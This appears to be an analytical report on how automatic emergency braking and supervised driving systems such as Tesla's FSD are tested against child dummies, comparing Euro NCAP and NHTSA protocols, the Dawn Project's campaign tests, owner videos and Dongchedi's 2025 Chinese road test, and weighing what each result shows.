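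That evidence doesn't obviously apply to the child test, which is run in daylight at speeds up to 50 km/h. The announcement includes no results for the child dummy, so it doesn't show whether current cars already meet that part of the standard. NHTSA also asked for data on unnecessary braking, which is a more general concern because a no-contact rule gives carmakers a reason to lower the threshold for braking.

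The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the proposal an "unnecessary delay" in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group finds the proposal especially hard to understand because the government is speeding up the approval of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. Carmakers already fit AEB, so the delay would not take it out of any car, but buyers would lose two years of assurance that it meets a minimum standard.

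American buyers have also had to wait for an official rating of pedestrian braking. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program gives a checkmark to each driver-assistance technology that meets its requirements. The agency had planned to include pedestrian braking from model year 2026 but changed that date (NHTSA, 2025).

### Tuning to a known test

Rating bodies and regulators publish their test conditions in advance so that carmakers know what to aim for and laboratories can repeat each other's tests. Engineers therefore know the dummy's size and speed, what stands beside the road, and where the dummy will be when the car arrives. They can adjust the software until the car does well under exactly those conditions.

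Suppose a system brakes on fairly weak evidence when a small figure crosses the road at a right angle at 5 km/h, and waits for stronger evidence in every other case. It would score well and rarely brake without cause, but it might respond late to a child running diagonally at 9 km/h. Engineers could produce such a system unintentionally, because if they try each new software version on the same few runs and keep whichever scores best, the software will gradually come to suit those runs.

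Euro NCAP accepts that this is a problem. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues at Euro NCAP and its partner institutes, reports evidence that carmakers can optimise a system for a narrow set of test conditions without making it equally good outside them. The paper doesn't name any manufacturer or estimate how common this is.

One remedy is to test more conditions. Euro NCAP's scenario for a car following a braking car used to have four cases. The 2026 version combines eleven speeds with seven impact points, for a total of 77 cases. The laboratory picks cases at random, so a carmaker that wants full marks has to make the system work in most of them.

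The other remedy is a set of what Euro NCAP calls robustness layers, each of which changes one feature of a standard run. Ten of them apply to the obstructed-child scenario, and Euro NCAP checks four of these on the track:

- The dummy moves at 8 or 3 km/h instead of 5.
- The dummy starts closer, with a run-up that is 25% shorter.
- The dummy's path is 20 degrees off the usual line.
- A human driver takes over the steering and accelerator from the robots four seconds before the predicted collision. To avoid reacting to the dummy, the driver may look at a phone or the car's screen.

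The laboratory randomly picks one of the layers that the carmaker claims its system can handle. If the car does worse than it should, the layer counts as failed and the laboratory repeats the run without it. A layer that fails in two pedestrian scenarios counts as failed in all of them, so a weakness in the adult runs can lower the car's score in the child runs.

The carmaker submits data from real driving for the other six layers: a different type of pedestrian, different clothing or accessories, bad weather, low sun, glare from another car's headlamps, and a different arrangement of parked vehicles. Euro NCAP may ask for a track test of headlamp glare or the parked vehicles, but does not routinely do so. Clutter such as bins and traffic signs counts in the scenarios where an adult crosses in plain view, but not in the obstructed-child scenario.

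Some of the pass marks are low. When the dummy moves at 8 km/h or starts closer, the car passes as long as its result is not red. A car travelling at 60 km/h can therefore hit the dummy at up to 30 km/h and still pass. This is reasonable, since a faster child leaves less time to brake, but passing this layer does not show that a car avoids faster children.

### What changed conditions revealed

Before Euro NCAP settled the 2026 rules, its laboratories tried many variations on the standard tests. Palao and colleagues report that cars that did well in the standard runs mostly still did well when speeds and positions changed moderately. Results worsened when the car had less time to respond, as when a pedestrian came out from behind an obstruction on the near side and would be hit a quarter of the way across the car's front. The researchers attribute the decline to late detection and late braking,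 not to systems that were switched off or unavailable.

Changes to the dummy's speed, heading or starting position usually reduced braking performance more than changes to its surroundings or appearance. We would expect this if carmakers had tuned their systems to the standard movement, but it doesn't prove they did, because a faster dummy is harder to avoid however well the system is designed. A fall in performance is better evidence of tuning when the change leaves the car just as much time to respond as before.

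Some cars with high scores in the standard runs braked much less strongly when there were traffic cones along the route or a vehicle parked on the other side of the road from the crossing cyclist. Neither change necessarily hides the person or shortens the time available to react, and an attentive driver would hardly notice the difference. One explanation is that the systems were tuned to the test. Another is that the cones caused errors in the software's estimate of where the road goes, which could also happen in a system that nobody had tuned to the test.

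The laboratories also tried dressing the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, keeping its legs still, making it jog on the spot, placing a second pedestrian beside it, and having the car weave gently as it approached. Palao and colleagues summarise these trials for four unnamed cars by the share of runs in which performance fell. They describe the research as exploratory and qualitative, and most of the pedestrian trials used an adult who crossed in plain view. The results are good evidence that small changes can greatly affect how some cars perform, but they cannot show how many cars on sale have this weakness or how large it is for children.

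The new rules give carmakers only a modest reason to fix it. Robustness layers account for about 10% of the points, compared with about 80% for the standard range. For the obstructed child, the ten layers are worth 0.25 points in total, or 0.025 each. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car can cope poorly with variation and still earn a moderate to good rating, and that Euro NCAP is "not fully independent" where it relies on carmakers' own data. They expect robustness to count for more in later versions, and the next major update is due in 2029.

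Engineers can tune a system to the robustness layers too, because the protocol states them to the nearest kilometre per hour. The more speeds, angles and positions a test covers, the less this matters, because a system tuned to pass it is closer to one that works in general. The dummy is harder to vary. Every track run for the obstructed child uses the same target with the same gait. Software that recognises that target may still miss a child with a scooter or a large coat, and only the carmaker's own data cover such cases.

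### What a good score establishes

A car that does well in Euro NCAP's obstructed-child scenario has shown that it can detect a small figure soon after it appears and brake hard without help from the driver. The result is unlikely to be luck, because the checks are random and cover day and night. The score is a sound basis for choosing between two cars tested under the same version of the protocol, but comparing a 2026 car with a 2019 one, or a European result with an American one, is unreliable because speeds and pass marks differ.

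A test score doesn't estimate how many real children a car would avoid hitting, because the test fixes in advance how often children step out, how fast they move and how much warning they give. Real performance also depends on the car's condition. After a few years the tyres are worn, and dirt on the windscreen may obscure the camera's view. A software update can also make the braking better or worse. Crash records can show whether AEB reduces injuries overall, but they seldom include enough cases to measure its effect for children who emerge from behind parked cars.

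AAA's poor results are not evidence that cars with AEB were more dangerous to children than cars without it. If AEB never reacts to a child, the child is in the same danger as with a car that lacks it, unless the driver has become less careful by relying on it. The results are a strong argument against such reliance, and AAA advised drivers to treat the technology only as a backup.

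## Campaigners' tests of Tesla's supervised driving system

AAA, the insurers' institute, Euro NCAP and NHTSA designed their child-dummy tests for automatic emergency braking (AEB), not for supervised driving systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). The best-known child-dummy tests of FSD come from the Dawn Project, an American group that campaigns to ban FSD. The car hit the dummy in every such test the group has reported.

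Dan O'Dowd, a software entrepreneur, founded the group in 2021 and is its only funder, according to a February press release by The Dawn Project (2025). He also runs Green Hills Software, which sells carmakers operating systems and programming tools, including for automated driving, so Tesla's rivals are potential customers. In 2022 he ran for the US Senate with FSD as his single issue, broadcast videos against it as campaign advertisements, and won about 1% of the primary vote.

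This is a good reason to check how the group set up its runs and which ones it published, though it doesn't mean the filmed collisions didn't happen. Some of the group's claims go far beyond what a dummy test could establish. Hetzner (2022) reports in *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* that the group claimed FSD would kill millions of people a day if it drove unsupervised.

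### The tests from 2022 to 2025

| Date | FSD version | Place | Dummy | Approach speed | Reported contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Beta 10.12.2 | Willow Springs racetrack, California | Stationary, in a lane of cones | 40 mph at the start | 3 of 3 runs |
| October 2022 | Beta 10.69.2.2 | Public road, Goleta, California | Moving, 74 or 122 cm tall | 15 to 55 mph | 15 of 15 runs |
| August 2023 (published) | Not given | Private road | Stationary, in the lane | Not given | Contact in the filmed run |
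| February 2025 (published) | 13 | Not given | Crossing in front of a stopped school bus | Not given | Contact, number of runs not given |
| June 2025 | 13.2.9 | Street in Austin, Texas | Moving, near a stopped school bus | 20 to 25 mph | 8 of 8 runs |

In the first test, the car had plenty of time to stop. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving smear campaign releases 'test'* (2022) quotes the group's description of the test, in which cones marked out a lane 120 yards (110 m) long with a clothed mannequin at the far end. A professional driver brought a Tesla Model 3 up to 40 mph, switched on FSD as he entered the lane, and then did not touch the wheel or pedals for about 100 yards. The group reported impacts at 24, 27 and 25 mph. With a 0.3 s delay before braking, a car can stop from 40 mph in about 25 m.

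For the October test, the group moved to a public road with a 55 mph limit and pulled mannequins across it from the side. The Dawn Project (2022) reports that the car hit the smaller mannequin even at 15 mph and the larger one at 20 mph. The larger mannequin was about as tall as a seven-year-old, and the smaller, at 29 inches, was about as tall as a one-year-old. None of the official tests uses a moving dummy that small. The group did not say how far ahead of the car the mannequins came out. A car that starts braking after 0.3 s needs less than 5 m to stop from 15 mph but about 45 m from 55 mph, so the collisions at low speed are stronger evidence against FSD, unless the testers pulled the mannequin out almost in front of the bumper.

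The 2023 test also covered the camera system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. The Los Angeles Times' *Watch this giant teddy bear ‘drive’ a Tesla* (2023) describes how a car with a giant teddy bear in the driver's seat hit a child mannequin and drove on, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

In February 2025, the group tested version 13 because Tesla supporters had said it stopped for school buses. The group reported that the car still passed a stopped bus with its stop sign out and red lights flashing, and hit a child dummy in front of the bus. A few months later, the group pulled a dummy into the path of a Model Y running version 13.2.9. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test*, the car's screen showed the dummy as a pedestrian, but the car did not slow down.

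The Austin demonstration followed on 12 June 2025, days before Tesla was due to start a robotaxi service in the city. The group worked with two protest organisations, Tesla Takedown and ResistAustin. Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla’s First Robotaxis Safe For U.S. Roads?* describes the set-up. A school bus stood in the other lane a few hundred yards from a Model Y. After the car began accelerating to 25 mph, the bus driver switched on the flashing lights and extended the stop arm. A volunteer then put the dummy in the car's path. The team ran the test eight times.

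Reports differ on the number of runs. A press release by The Dawn Project (2025) counts eight runs and eight collisions, but NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* reports that the car failed "all six times". Eight is very probably right, because a local newspaper, The Austin Chronicle, also describes the car running over an eighth and final dummy. NewsNation's crew may have seen only part of the demonstration. The car failed every run either way, and two more runs add little evidence when the sample is so small.

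The group appears not to have published a child-dummy test of version 14, which it received in October 2025. In posts over the following weeks, O'Dowd (2025) alleged that this version drove through a 15 mph school zone at 31 mph, tried to overtake a line of cars behind a school bus, and reversed into a child's bicycle. None of those posts describes a dummy test. The report that The Dawn Project (2026) sent to Congress in April still used the Austin test as its child-dummy evidence. The group's child-dummy results therefore appear to come only from older software, which may have been worse or better at stopping for children than the software in current Teslas.

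In 2022 the group asked the US regulator, NHTSA, for an emergency recall, and in July 2025 it called on legislators to ban the software, as Autobody News' *Group Calls for Tesla Full Self-Driving Software Ban After Failed Safety Tests* reports. In the April 2026 report, the group instead asked for real-time crash reporting, a public register of the conditions in which each system may operate, and an end to what it calls the "Level 2 loophole", which exempts supervised systems from most rules for automated vehicles.

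### Was FSD switched on in June 2022?

The day after the group released an advertisement showing the Willow Springs test, Electrek argued that FSD was never on during the test. In the advertisement, the driver presses the stalk that activates the system, but the line showing the car's planned path stays grey and the steering-wheel icon does not appear. Electrek suggested that FSD could not start on a closed racetrack because it needs map data.

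The group replied with a sworn statement from the driver, Art Haynie, that he had switched on FSD. The supporting exhibit was weak because it showed the warning that appears when an owner accepts the terms for FSD in the settings menu, not a screen that appears when the system starts driving. The group then released cabin footage, which was much better evidence. Stumpf (2022), in *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin*, judged that the screen appeared to show FSD engaged, and Electrek conceded in an update that the group had activated it.

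Electrek still found a discrepancy in the new footage. In the first run, the car alerted the driver to take the wheel long before the impact and hit the mannequin at under 20 mph, although the group had reported no impact below 24 mph. Electrek concluded that the group was manipulating its results. Careless record-keeping or footage from a run that the group had not counted would also explain the mismatch. Whichever is true, the published speeds are unreliable and the advertisement does not show what it was supposed to.

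The reported speeds don't show whether FSD was on. Slowing from 40 to about 25 mph over 100 yards takes an average deceleration of only about 1 m/s², far less than emergency braking. Electrek thought FSD had failed to activate and the car was slowing by itself, as electric cars do when nobody presses the accelerator. But FSD might also slow down gently if it couldn't reliably interpret an unfamiliar lane. The instruction to take the wheel doesn't show that the car had detected the mannequin either, because Haynie had his hands off the wheel and FSD warns inattentive drivers even when nothing is in the way.

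Even if FSD was off, the car should have had AEB to fall back on, and it still hit a figure that had been in plain view for about 100 yards. A stationary mannequin may be harder for AEB to recognise than the walking dummies in official tests, but the collision would then be a failure of Tesla's AEB instead of FSD.

The racetrack and the cones are better grounds for criticism. The later footage shows that FSD could run at Willow Springs, but it may have driven worse there than on a mapped street. Cones alone can weaken a car's braking, as they did for some cars in Palao and colleagues' trials. At Willow Springs, they also left the car less room to steer around the mannequin. Roadworks have cones too, so failing between them is a real weakness, but it may not appear on an ordinary street.

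The Goleta test answers most of these objections, because the group ran it on a public road and had the driver show FSD's display to the camera on each run. However, it differed from the first test, at Willow Springs, where the mannequin stood still. The Goleta mannequins moved, so the car had an unknown and possibly very short time to react. The 2023 test used a stationary mannequin away from a racetrack, but the road was private.

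### Tesla's demand and the owners' own tests

Tesla's *Cease and Desist* (2022), which its lawyers sent to O'Dowd on 11 August, calls the tests "seriously deceptive and likely fraudulent", relying largely on Electrek's article. It told the group to take down the racetrack videos, publish a retraction within 24 hours, say who had paid for the tests, and name any regulator that had endorsed the method. O'Dowd refused and promised to spend more on the campaign, according to a Washington Post report carried by IOL, a South African news site. In 2025, Jalopnik asked why Tesla had still not sued if the tests were fake. The lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence that the tests were genuine, since a company may prefer to avoid the publicity or the risk of having to hand over internal records.

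The letter states that FSD recognises children and, "when utilized properly", reacts to prevent a collision or make it less severe. Its main independent evidence is that the 2022 Model 3 and Model Y avoided the child dummy in tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Those tests measured AEB at up to 25 mph, not FSD. They are good evidence that Tesla's cameras and brakes could avoid a collision with a child dummy in daylight, which makes the Goleta collisions at 15 and 20 mph harder to explain. The mannequins may have entered the car's path later than the institute's dummy, the cars may not have recognised them, or FSD and AEB may have responded differently to the same scene.

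Owners responded with tests of their own. One told Teslarati, a site that covers Tesla, that he and his partner had cut a child-shaped figure out of a cardboard box, dressed it in a child's jacket and driven at it about eight times with FSD on. He said the car steered around it every time, and also avoided it in later runs when a neighbour pushed it into the road. The article doesn't give the speeds or distances, and its writer discloses a financial stake in Tesla's shares. Stumpf found that some owners posted videos of cars avoiding mannequins on residential streets, while other owners' cars hit their home-made dummies.

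These results are consistent with each other and with the Dawn Project's. A car may steer around a stationary figure on a wide street but hit one that crosses suddenly or stands between two rows of cones. To replicate the Willow Springs or Goleta test, an owner would have needed the same software version, approach speed and layout. For Goleta, the owner would also have needed to know how far away the car was when the mannequin came out, which the group did not state.

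A prominent Tesla supporter, who posts as Whole Mars Blog, publicly asked for parents willing to let their children stand in front of his car. He then filmed such a test with a parent behind the wheel. The car approached a mannequin and a real child slowly and stopped for both. CarAdvice's *Safety regulator condemns use of children in Tesla safety demonstration* reports that the video showed children as young as five running across the street or standing in it while FSD was on. The video's maker said the children were perfectly safe.

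NHTSA told owners never to devise their own test scenarios or use real people, especially children, in them. Bloomberg's *Don’t Use Your Kids to Test Tesla’s Safety Features, NHTSA Warns* (2022) quotes the agency's warning that such tests "could be highly dangerous". Tesla North's *YouTube Removes Tesla FSD Beta Test Video with Kids* (2022) reports that YouTube removed videos of the tests after the broadcaster CNBC asked about them, because YouTube's rules forbid showing minors in dangerous activities.

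The test with the children was uninformative as well as dangerous. A car moving at 5 mph can stop in about a metre, so a stop at low speed is very little evidence that FSD would stop in time for a child who runs out in front of a car doing 25 mph. However, the car in the video also stopped for the mannequin when it had time, which weakens the defence that FSD ignores mannequins because it detects that they are not children.

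### Selected runs, crude dummies and an idle driver

The Dawn Project decides which runs to publish, and a run in which the car stopped would not help its campaign. This potential bias is a serious problem for the Willow Springs test, where the footage and the reported speeds do not match. It matters less in Goleta, where the group published what it describes as a full video of the tests, and least in Austin, where reporters watched. The owners who posted successful stops had an incentive to leave out runs in which the car did not stop.

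Even if campaigners report every run honestly, they still choose the scenario. O'Dowd told Streetsblog USA that he had done dozens of similar tests in other states. Someone with that much practice can learn where FSD fails and stage the failure reliably. Eight collisions in eight runs show that the failure is repeatable under those conditions, which matters to an engineer who has to fix it, but they do not show how often an ordinary driver would meet those conditions. The group's account of the Goleta test also includes no comparison runs with an attentive human driver or another make of car, so it does not show how hard the task was.

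Accounts of the Austin dummies differ. Streetsblog USA calls the figure an inflatable child, The Austin Chronicle mentions plastic limbs, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla Phantom Braking & Pedestrian Safety Concerns Continue* (2025) describes a cardboard cutout and raises the question of whether a camera-based system could tell it from a real child. A standard dummy, which has moving legs, would have settled much of this argument.

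In the run that Jalopnik describes, however, the screen showed the dummy as a pedestrian. The fault was probably in predicting the dummy's path or deciding to brake, rather than in recognising it. This is not certain, because the software that draws the screen may be separate from the software that controls the brakes. A car should avoid hitting an object of that size in its lane, whether or not it is a child.

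Tesla's defenders also point out that FSD requires a driver who watches the road and is ready to take over. Carscoops, a car news site, argues that an attentive driver would have stopped for the school bus in Austin, so the collisions were in effect operator error. This is a fair objection to the claim that FSD will run over children when used as Tesla instructs, because the tests measured how the software performs without a driver's intervention.

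The objection that a driver should be watching is weaker for tests held just before the launch of a robotaxi service, because a company that plans to remove the driver has to know what the software does without one. It is unclear how closely the Austin results applied to the robotaxis. Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*, cites Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that the robotaxis used the same software as any new Model Y, while NewsNation cites him as saying that it was different. The objection also assumes that the driver is watching. The teddy bear test shows that, in at least one car in 2023, Tesla's monitoring system could fail to detect that nobody was.

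### Two failures in Austin

In the Austin test, the car had to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out, as the law requires, and avoid a dummy that entered its path. It failed both tasks in all eight runs, but the evidence is much stronger for its failure to stop for the bus.

The car had enough time to stop for the bus. At 25 mph a car takes about 16 s to cover 200 yards, and a gentle stop at 2 m/s² requires only about 31 m. The quality of the dummy does not explain why the car passed the bus, because the bus was real. A car that had stopped for the bus would not have reached the dummy.

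Two other accounts describe similar failures, but neither is independent of the Dawn Project. Asianet Newsable reports that the magazine Forbes documented a 90-minute drive in Los Angeles, in a car that the Dawn Project supplied, during which version 13.2.9 did not stop for a flashing school-bus sign. flyingpenguin's *Tesla Autopilot FSD Mode Ignores School Bus, Stop Sign, and Children* quotes an account of another O'Dowd demonstration, in which the car passed the bus eight times without stopping. The group also says that the Austin test recreated a 2023 crash in North Carolina, in which a Tesla hit a teenager getting off a school bus. However, Tesla Club Sweden's *Tesla’s Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*, a reposted news report, states that the driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, at highway speed.

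In an interview with School Transportation News about the group's 2023 Super Bowl advertisement, O'Dowd said that FSD misidentified the bus as a broken-down truck with its hazard lights on, so the car sometimes slowed but then drove around it. This would explain the car's behavior, but only Tesla's records could confirm it.

It is much less clear whether the car could have avoided the dummy. Some viewers of the video objected that no human could have stopped in time. CleanTechnica agrees that a human would probably have hit a child who dashed out like that, but adds that this does not excuse passing the bus. The reports do not give the dummy's distance ahead of the car when it entered the road. From 25 mph, a system with a 0.3 s delay needs 11.2 m to stop the car, while the average driver in Coley and colleagues' simulator would need 17.3 m. At that speed, if the dummy appeared 15 m ahead,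 the system would have stopped in time and the driver would not, but if it appeared 8 m ahead, both would have hit it.

The accounts also disagree about whether the car braked. Dnistran, describing the video, writes that the car was travelling at about 20 mph and braked to a full stop, but too late. An organiser from ResistAustin told Streetsblog USA that the car "kind of stopped" after it hit the dummy and then drove on. NewsNation reported that the car passed at full speed, and the Dawn Project's 2026 report says the software did not brake in any run. The report's claim is hard to accept, since the ResistAustin organiser, an ally of the Dawn Project, saw the car more or less stop. If the car braked only after the impact, it may not have responded to the dummy at all.

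In a later test by a Tesla owner, the car's response to a crossing dummy depended on how far ahead the dummy was. Fan (2025), in *Tesla owner puts FSD to the ultimate test by simulating pedestrians*, describes 14 runs filmed by the YouTuber Kyle Paul, who kept a foot on the brake. He used signs, cones, a dummy and, despite NHTSA's warning, his own son. The car did not slow for "slow down" signs, even with a child-sized dummy beside one. When a dummy crossed 75 to 85 feet (23 to 26 m) ahead, the car slowed or stopped in most runs. When the dummy crossed within 15 feet (4.6 m), the car showed it on the screen but hit it.

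The failure at 15 feet is weak evidence about the software if the car was travelling at normal street speed, because even with a delay of only 0.3 s, no car can stop in that distance from more than about 14 mph. Paul's results at 75 feet are more useful, because they show that this car could respond to a crossing dummy when it had room. Tests at distances between these two would best show whether the car hits the dummy because the system is slow or because stopping in time is impossible. At 25 mph, a car that brakes after 0.3 s needs about 37 feet to stop and the average simulator driver needs about 57 feet, so runs with the dummy crossing 40 to 55 feet ahead would show whether FSD brakes sooner than a person.

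## The 2025 Chinese comparison of 26 cars in city traffic scenes

In July 2025, a month after the Austin demonstration, the Chinese car-media company Dongchedi published a much larger test of supervised driving systems. It ran 36 cars through six highway scenes and 26 of them through nine city scenes. Two of the city scenes included child dummies. Unlike the Dawn Project, Dongchedi tested cars from many makers in the same scenes.

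TechNode (2025) describes Dongchedi as a platform backed by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and names the state broadcaster CCTV as its partner in the test.

### Closed public roads

Dongchedi closed a stretch of highway and two city locations: a large roundabout and a road with several junctions without traffic lights. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* points out that systems that follow a navigation route may not start on a closed track. Using real roads therefore avoided the kind of dispute that followed the Willow Springs test.

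The highway scenes included roadworks at night, a stopped car that came into view when the vehicle ahead swerved, and a boar crossing the road. In the city, the cars had to enter the roundabout, make a U-turn, and cope with scooters, a reversing car and pedestrians. All the city runs took place by day, in good weather and at fairly low speeds.

Bridging News, a news service in Chongqing, reported that each car had one attempt at each scene. Electrek's account suggests that Dongchedi did not apply this rule strictly. A Tesla Model 3 first entered the roundabout by the bicycle lane and took the correct lane on a second try. The roundabout is not among the four scenes that the Model 3 failed, so Dongchedi either overlooked the mistake or scored the second try.

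### Four dummies run into the road

In the third city scene, the car made a sharp U-turn and drove along the road through the middle of the roundabout. Two scooters in the next lane stopped to let four child dummies cross, and the dummies ran out in front of the car. An attentive driver would probably have taken the stopped scooters as a warning.

Electrek reports that 11 cars hit the dummies, and Bridging News reports that 58% of cars, or about 15 of the 26, stopped safely. Together, these figures account for all 26 cars. But Electrek also reports that some cars never reached the scene because their systems switched off during the U-turn, and neither outlet explains how Dongchedi counted those cars.

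The missing cars may have reached the dummies on a later try, or after the driver had steered them through the turn, in which case 58% is correct. A Zeekr drove into the bushes several times on its way to this scene, so Dongchedi gave at least one car more than one try. Dongchedi may instead have counted the missing cars as having avoided the dummies. If there were three of them, only 12 of the 23 cars that arrived stopped, or 52%. Or the 11 may include every car that failed, even those that never arrived. In that case, with three missing cars, 15 of 23 stopped, or 65%.

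Even with three cars unaccounted for, between a third and a half of the cars that met the dummies hit them. Enough cars stopped to show that stopping in time was possible, which the Dawn Project's tests never established. But the accounts give no speeds or distances, so some cars may have had less room to stop than others.

Both Teslas passed this scene. A month earlier in Austin, a Tesla running FSD had hit the dummy in all eight runs. The two results are compatible, because Tesla sells a different version of FSD in China and the dummies in Austin may have appeared much closer to the car. But the Chinese result is evidence against any claim that FSD generally fails to stop for child dummies.

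### Slowing for children at the roadside

Some cars detected the child dummies early, slowed down, and stopped when the dummies ran out in front of them. AEB tests cannot measure this early slowing because they fix the approach speed, whereas Dongchedi's test let the driving systems set their own speed.

Some of the cars that hit the dummies may have detected them just as early but carried on because nobody was yet in their lane. To explain a similar fault, Lu Guangquan, a traffic-safety specialist, told Dongchedi that a system trained on human driving will learn to ignore the right of way at roundabouts if the drivers in its training data often do. A system could learn in the same way not to slow down for children at the kerb.

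The scene is a fairly easy test of anticipation because the two stopping scooters and the four children about to cross are all cues to slow down. With a single child behind a parked van, a system would have none of these cues and would have to slow down for the van itself to avoid the child. Dongchedi's results do not show whether any of these cars would do so.

### The child dummy at the crossing

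In the last city scene, the car turned sharply left at a junction while a scooter turned in front of it. A child dummy was on the crossing on the far side. A Denza Z9 ran over the dummy and kept driving, and a Toyota bZ3X hit both the scooter and the dummy. Electrek does not report how many cars hit the dummy, so this scene's pass rate cannot be compared with the 58% at the roundabout.

Like the Denza, many cars kept driving after a collision until the test driver intervened. This would be dangerous for a real child, who might be lying in front of the wheels or under the car.

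### What the totals count

The counts in ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* give the following pass rates.

| Part of the test | Possible runs | Runs counted | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway (36 cars, 6 scenes) | 216 | 183 | 44 | 24.0% |
| City (26 cars, 9 scenes) | 234 | 233 | 103 | 44.2% |
| Both | 450 | 416 | 147 | 35.3% |

Bridging News gives the overall average as 35.74%, slightly more than the 35.3% in the table. The most likely reason is that Dongchedi averaged the pass rates of the 15 scenes, which gives each scene equal weight regardless of how many cars were tested in it. This method would give 35.74% if the six highway scenes averaged about 23%, which is close to the 24% for all highway runs combined.

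Most of the missing runs were on the highway. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* reports that some cars were too damaged to continue, including a Mercedes that lost its radar sensor when it hit the boar. Dongchedi also tested only each brand's best car in some of the harder scenes. This probably raised the highway pass rate, because weaker cars skipped scenes they would likely have failed. The article's headline mentions "216 crashes", but 216 is the number of runs there would have been if every car had attempted every scene.

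These totals reflect more than collisions. In the fourth city scene, every car avoided the broken-down vehicle in its lane, yet the Model 3 still failed. Dongchedi evidently also marked cars down for getting stuck or going the wrong way. The totals are also a poor measure of how the cars respond to children, who appeared in only two of the 15 scenes. A car could hit a child dummy in both and still pass 87% of the scenes.

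A car's rank depended heavily on which scenes Dongchedi chose. *Real-World ADAS Tests On Chinese Highways And Urban Roads* (Keran, 2025) reports that the Wey Lanshan, a Chinese SUV, came third on the highway but was among the worst cars in the city. The Model 3 passed five of six highway scenes but only five of nine in the city. The Toyota bZ3X passed seven city scenes and ranked well above the Model 3 there, but it failed at least one of the two scenes with child dummies and ran over a dummy, while the Model 3 passed both.

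### Disputes over the method

According to ChinaEVHome, some bloggers objected that speeds and following distances differed between cars in Dongchedi's test, and others suspected that people in the cars had interfered. Bridging News also reports an allegation that the sensors were blocked in some runs. Dongchedi replied that it had tested every car under standard conditions.

Different speeds are a flaw in the test only if the testers chose them. If a system approached the children too fast, that was part of its performance, and holding every car to the same speed would have hidden it. Following distance matters in highway scenes with a vehicle ahead, but hardly matters for the children at the roundabout. Interference by the driver would be more serious, because pressing the accelerator can override the system's braking. Bridging News and ChinaEVHome report this suspicion without evidence.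 The cars' internal records would be the best way to check it.

Critics also complained that the scenes were too extreme to represent ordinary driving. This is a reasonable objection to treating 44% as the chance that a car will cope with city traffic, but it is weaker for the child scenes because children run into roads and use crossings.

One attempt per scene is weak evidence about any single car, and some of the highway results look like chance. Aito, a brand that uses Huawei's driving system, entered three models. The most expensive, the M9, passed three of six scenes, the M8 one of six and the M7 two of five. The M9 failed the scene with roadworks and a truck, but the M7 passed it. The city results were more consistent. Cars with similar systems tended to behave alike even when they came from different brands, and two cars with Huawei's system, the Luxeed R7 and the Avatr 12, came second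 and third. The city test therefore probably measured real differences between systems, although a gap of one or two scenes between two cars means little.

Dongchedi defended itself on 24 July, the day after the release. According to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*, the company complained that people were using the videos to spread false claims. It also said that the results applied only to the scenes tested and did not measure a system's overall ability. That is the right way to read the results, but publishing the number of scenes each car passed made it almost inevitable that people would rank the cars.

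### Carmakers and officials respond

Elon Musk promoted a post on X saying Tesla had achieved the top results in China "despite having no local training data". The Model X did come first in the city scenes and passed as many highway scenes as any other car, but the Model 3 finished behind several Chinese cars in the city. Grace Tao, a Tesla vice-president in China, was more restrained, saying rankings were not the point.

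The Huawei-backed alliance that includes Aito and Luxeed acknowledged the test but declined to comment. Peng Baolin, a deputy general manager at Toyota's joint venture with the Chinese carmaker GAC, publicised the bZ3X's seven passes but stressed that even the best systems only assist the driver. Shao Mingfeng of Voyah, a brand that did not take part, called for mandatory national safety standards.

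CCTV first presented the videos as a joint project with Dongchedi, then edited its post to remove its own name. Bridging News gives no reason. On the day of the release, Wang Qiang, head of the Ministry of Public Security's traffic bureau, said that every "intelligent driving" system then on sale in China was driver assistance and that the driver remained responsible. Officials had been watching these systems more closely since March 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 with driver assistance was involved in a fatal crash.

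The China Automotive Engineering Research Institute, a state-linked laboratory, has since tested more than 40 models. GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025) reports that the city scenes included crossing pedestrians and that Chinese systems had improved significantly overall. The article gives no pass rates, so readers cannot check this claim against Dongchedi's results.

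### The national standard

China has issued a mandatory safety standard for supervised driving systems, GB 47955—2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China have such a system, and more than 30% have one that can follow a navigation route. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) began work on the standard in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), so it was not simply a reaction to Dongchedi's 2025 videos. Approval involves track tests, road trials and a review of the manufacturer's documents.

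The draft for public comment, MIIT's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), contains three track trials with a child dummy:

- The driver tells the system to change lanes. The dummy stands in the middle of the new lane, 5 m beyond the point where the car normally completes the manoeuvre.
- The dummy stands in the car's lane on an S-shaped bend. If the system works at night, the laboratory repeats this trial in the dark.
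- The car turns left at a junction without working traffic lights while the dummy crosses its path at 5 km/h.

The system must stay switched on and the car must not touch the dummy. The car approaches at the highest speed the driver can set, so the trials are harder in terms of speed than Dongchedi's low-speed scenes. But the laboratory runs each trial only once, and only for navigation-based systems that work on ordinary roads. Simpler systems have no child trial because they work only on highways and urban expressways.

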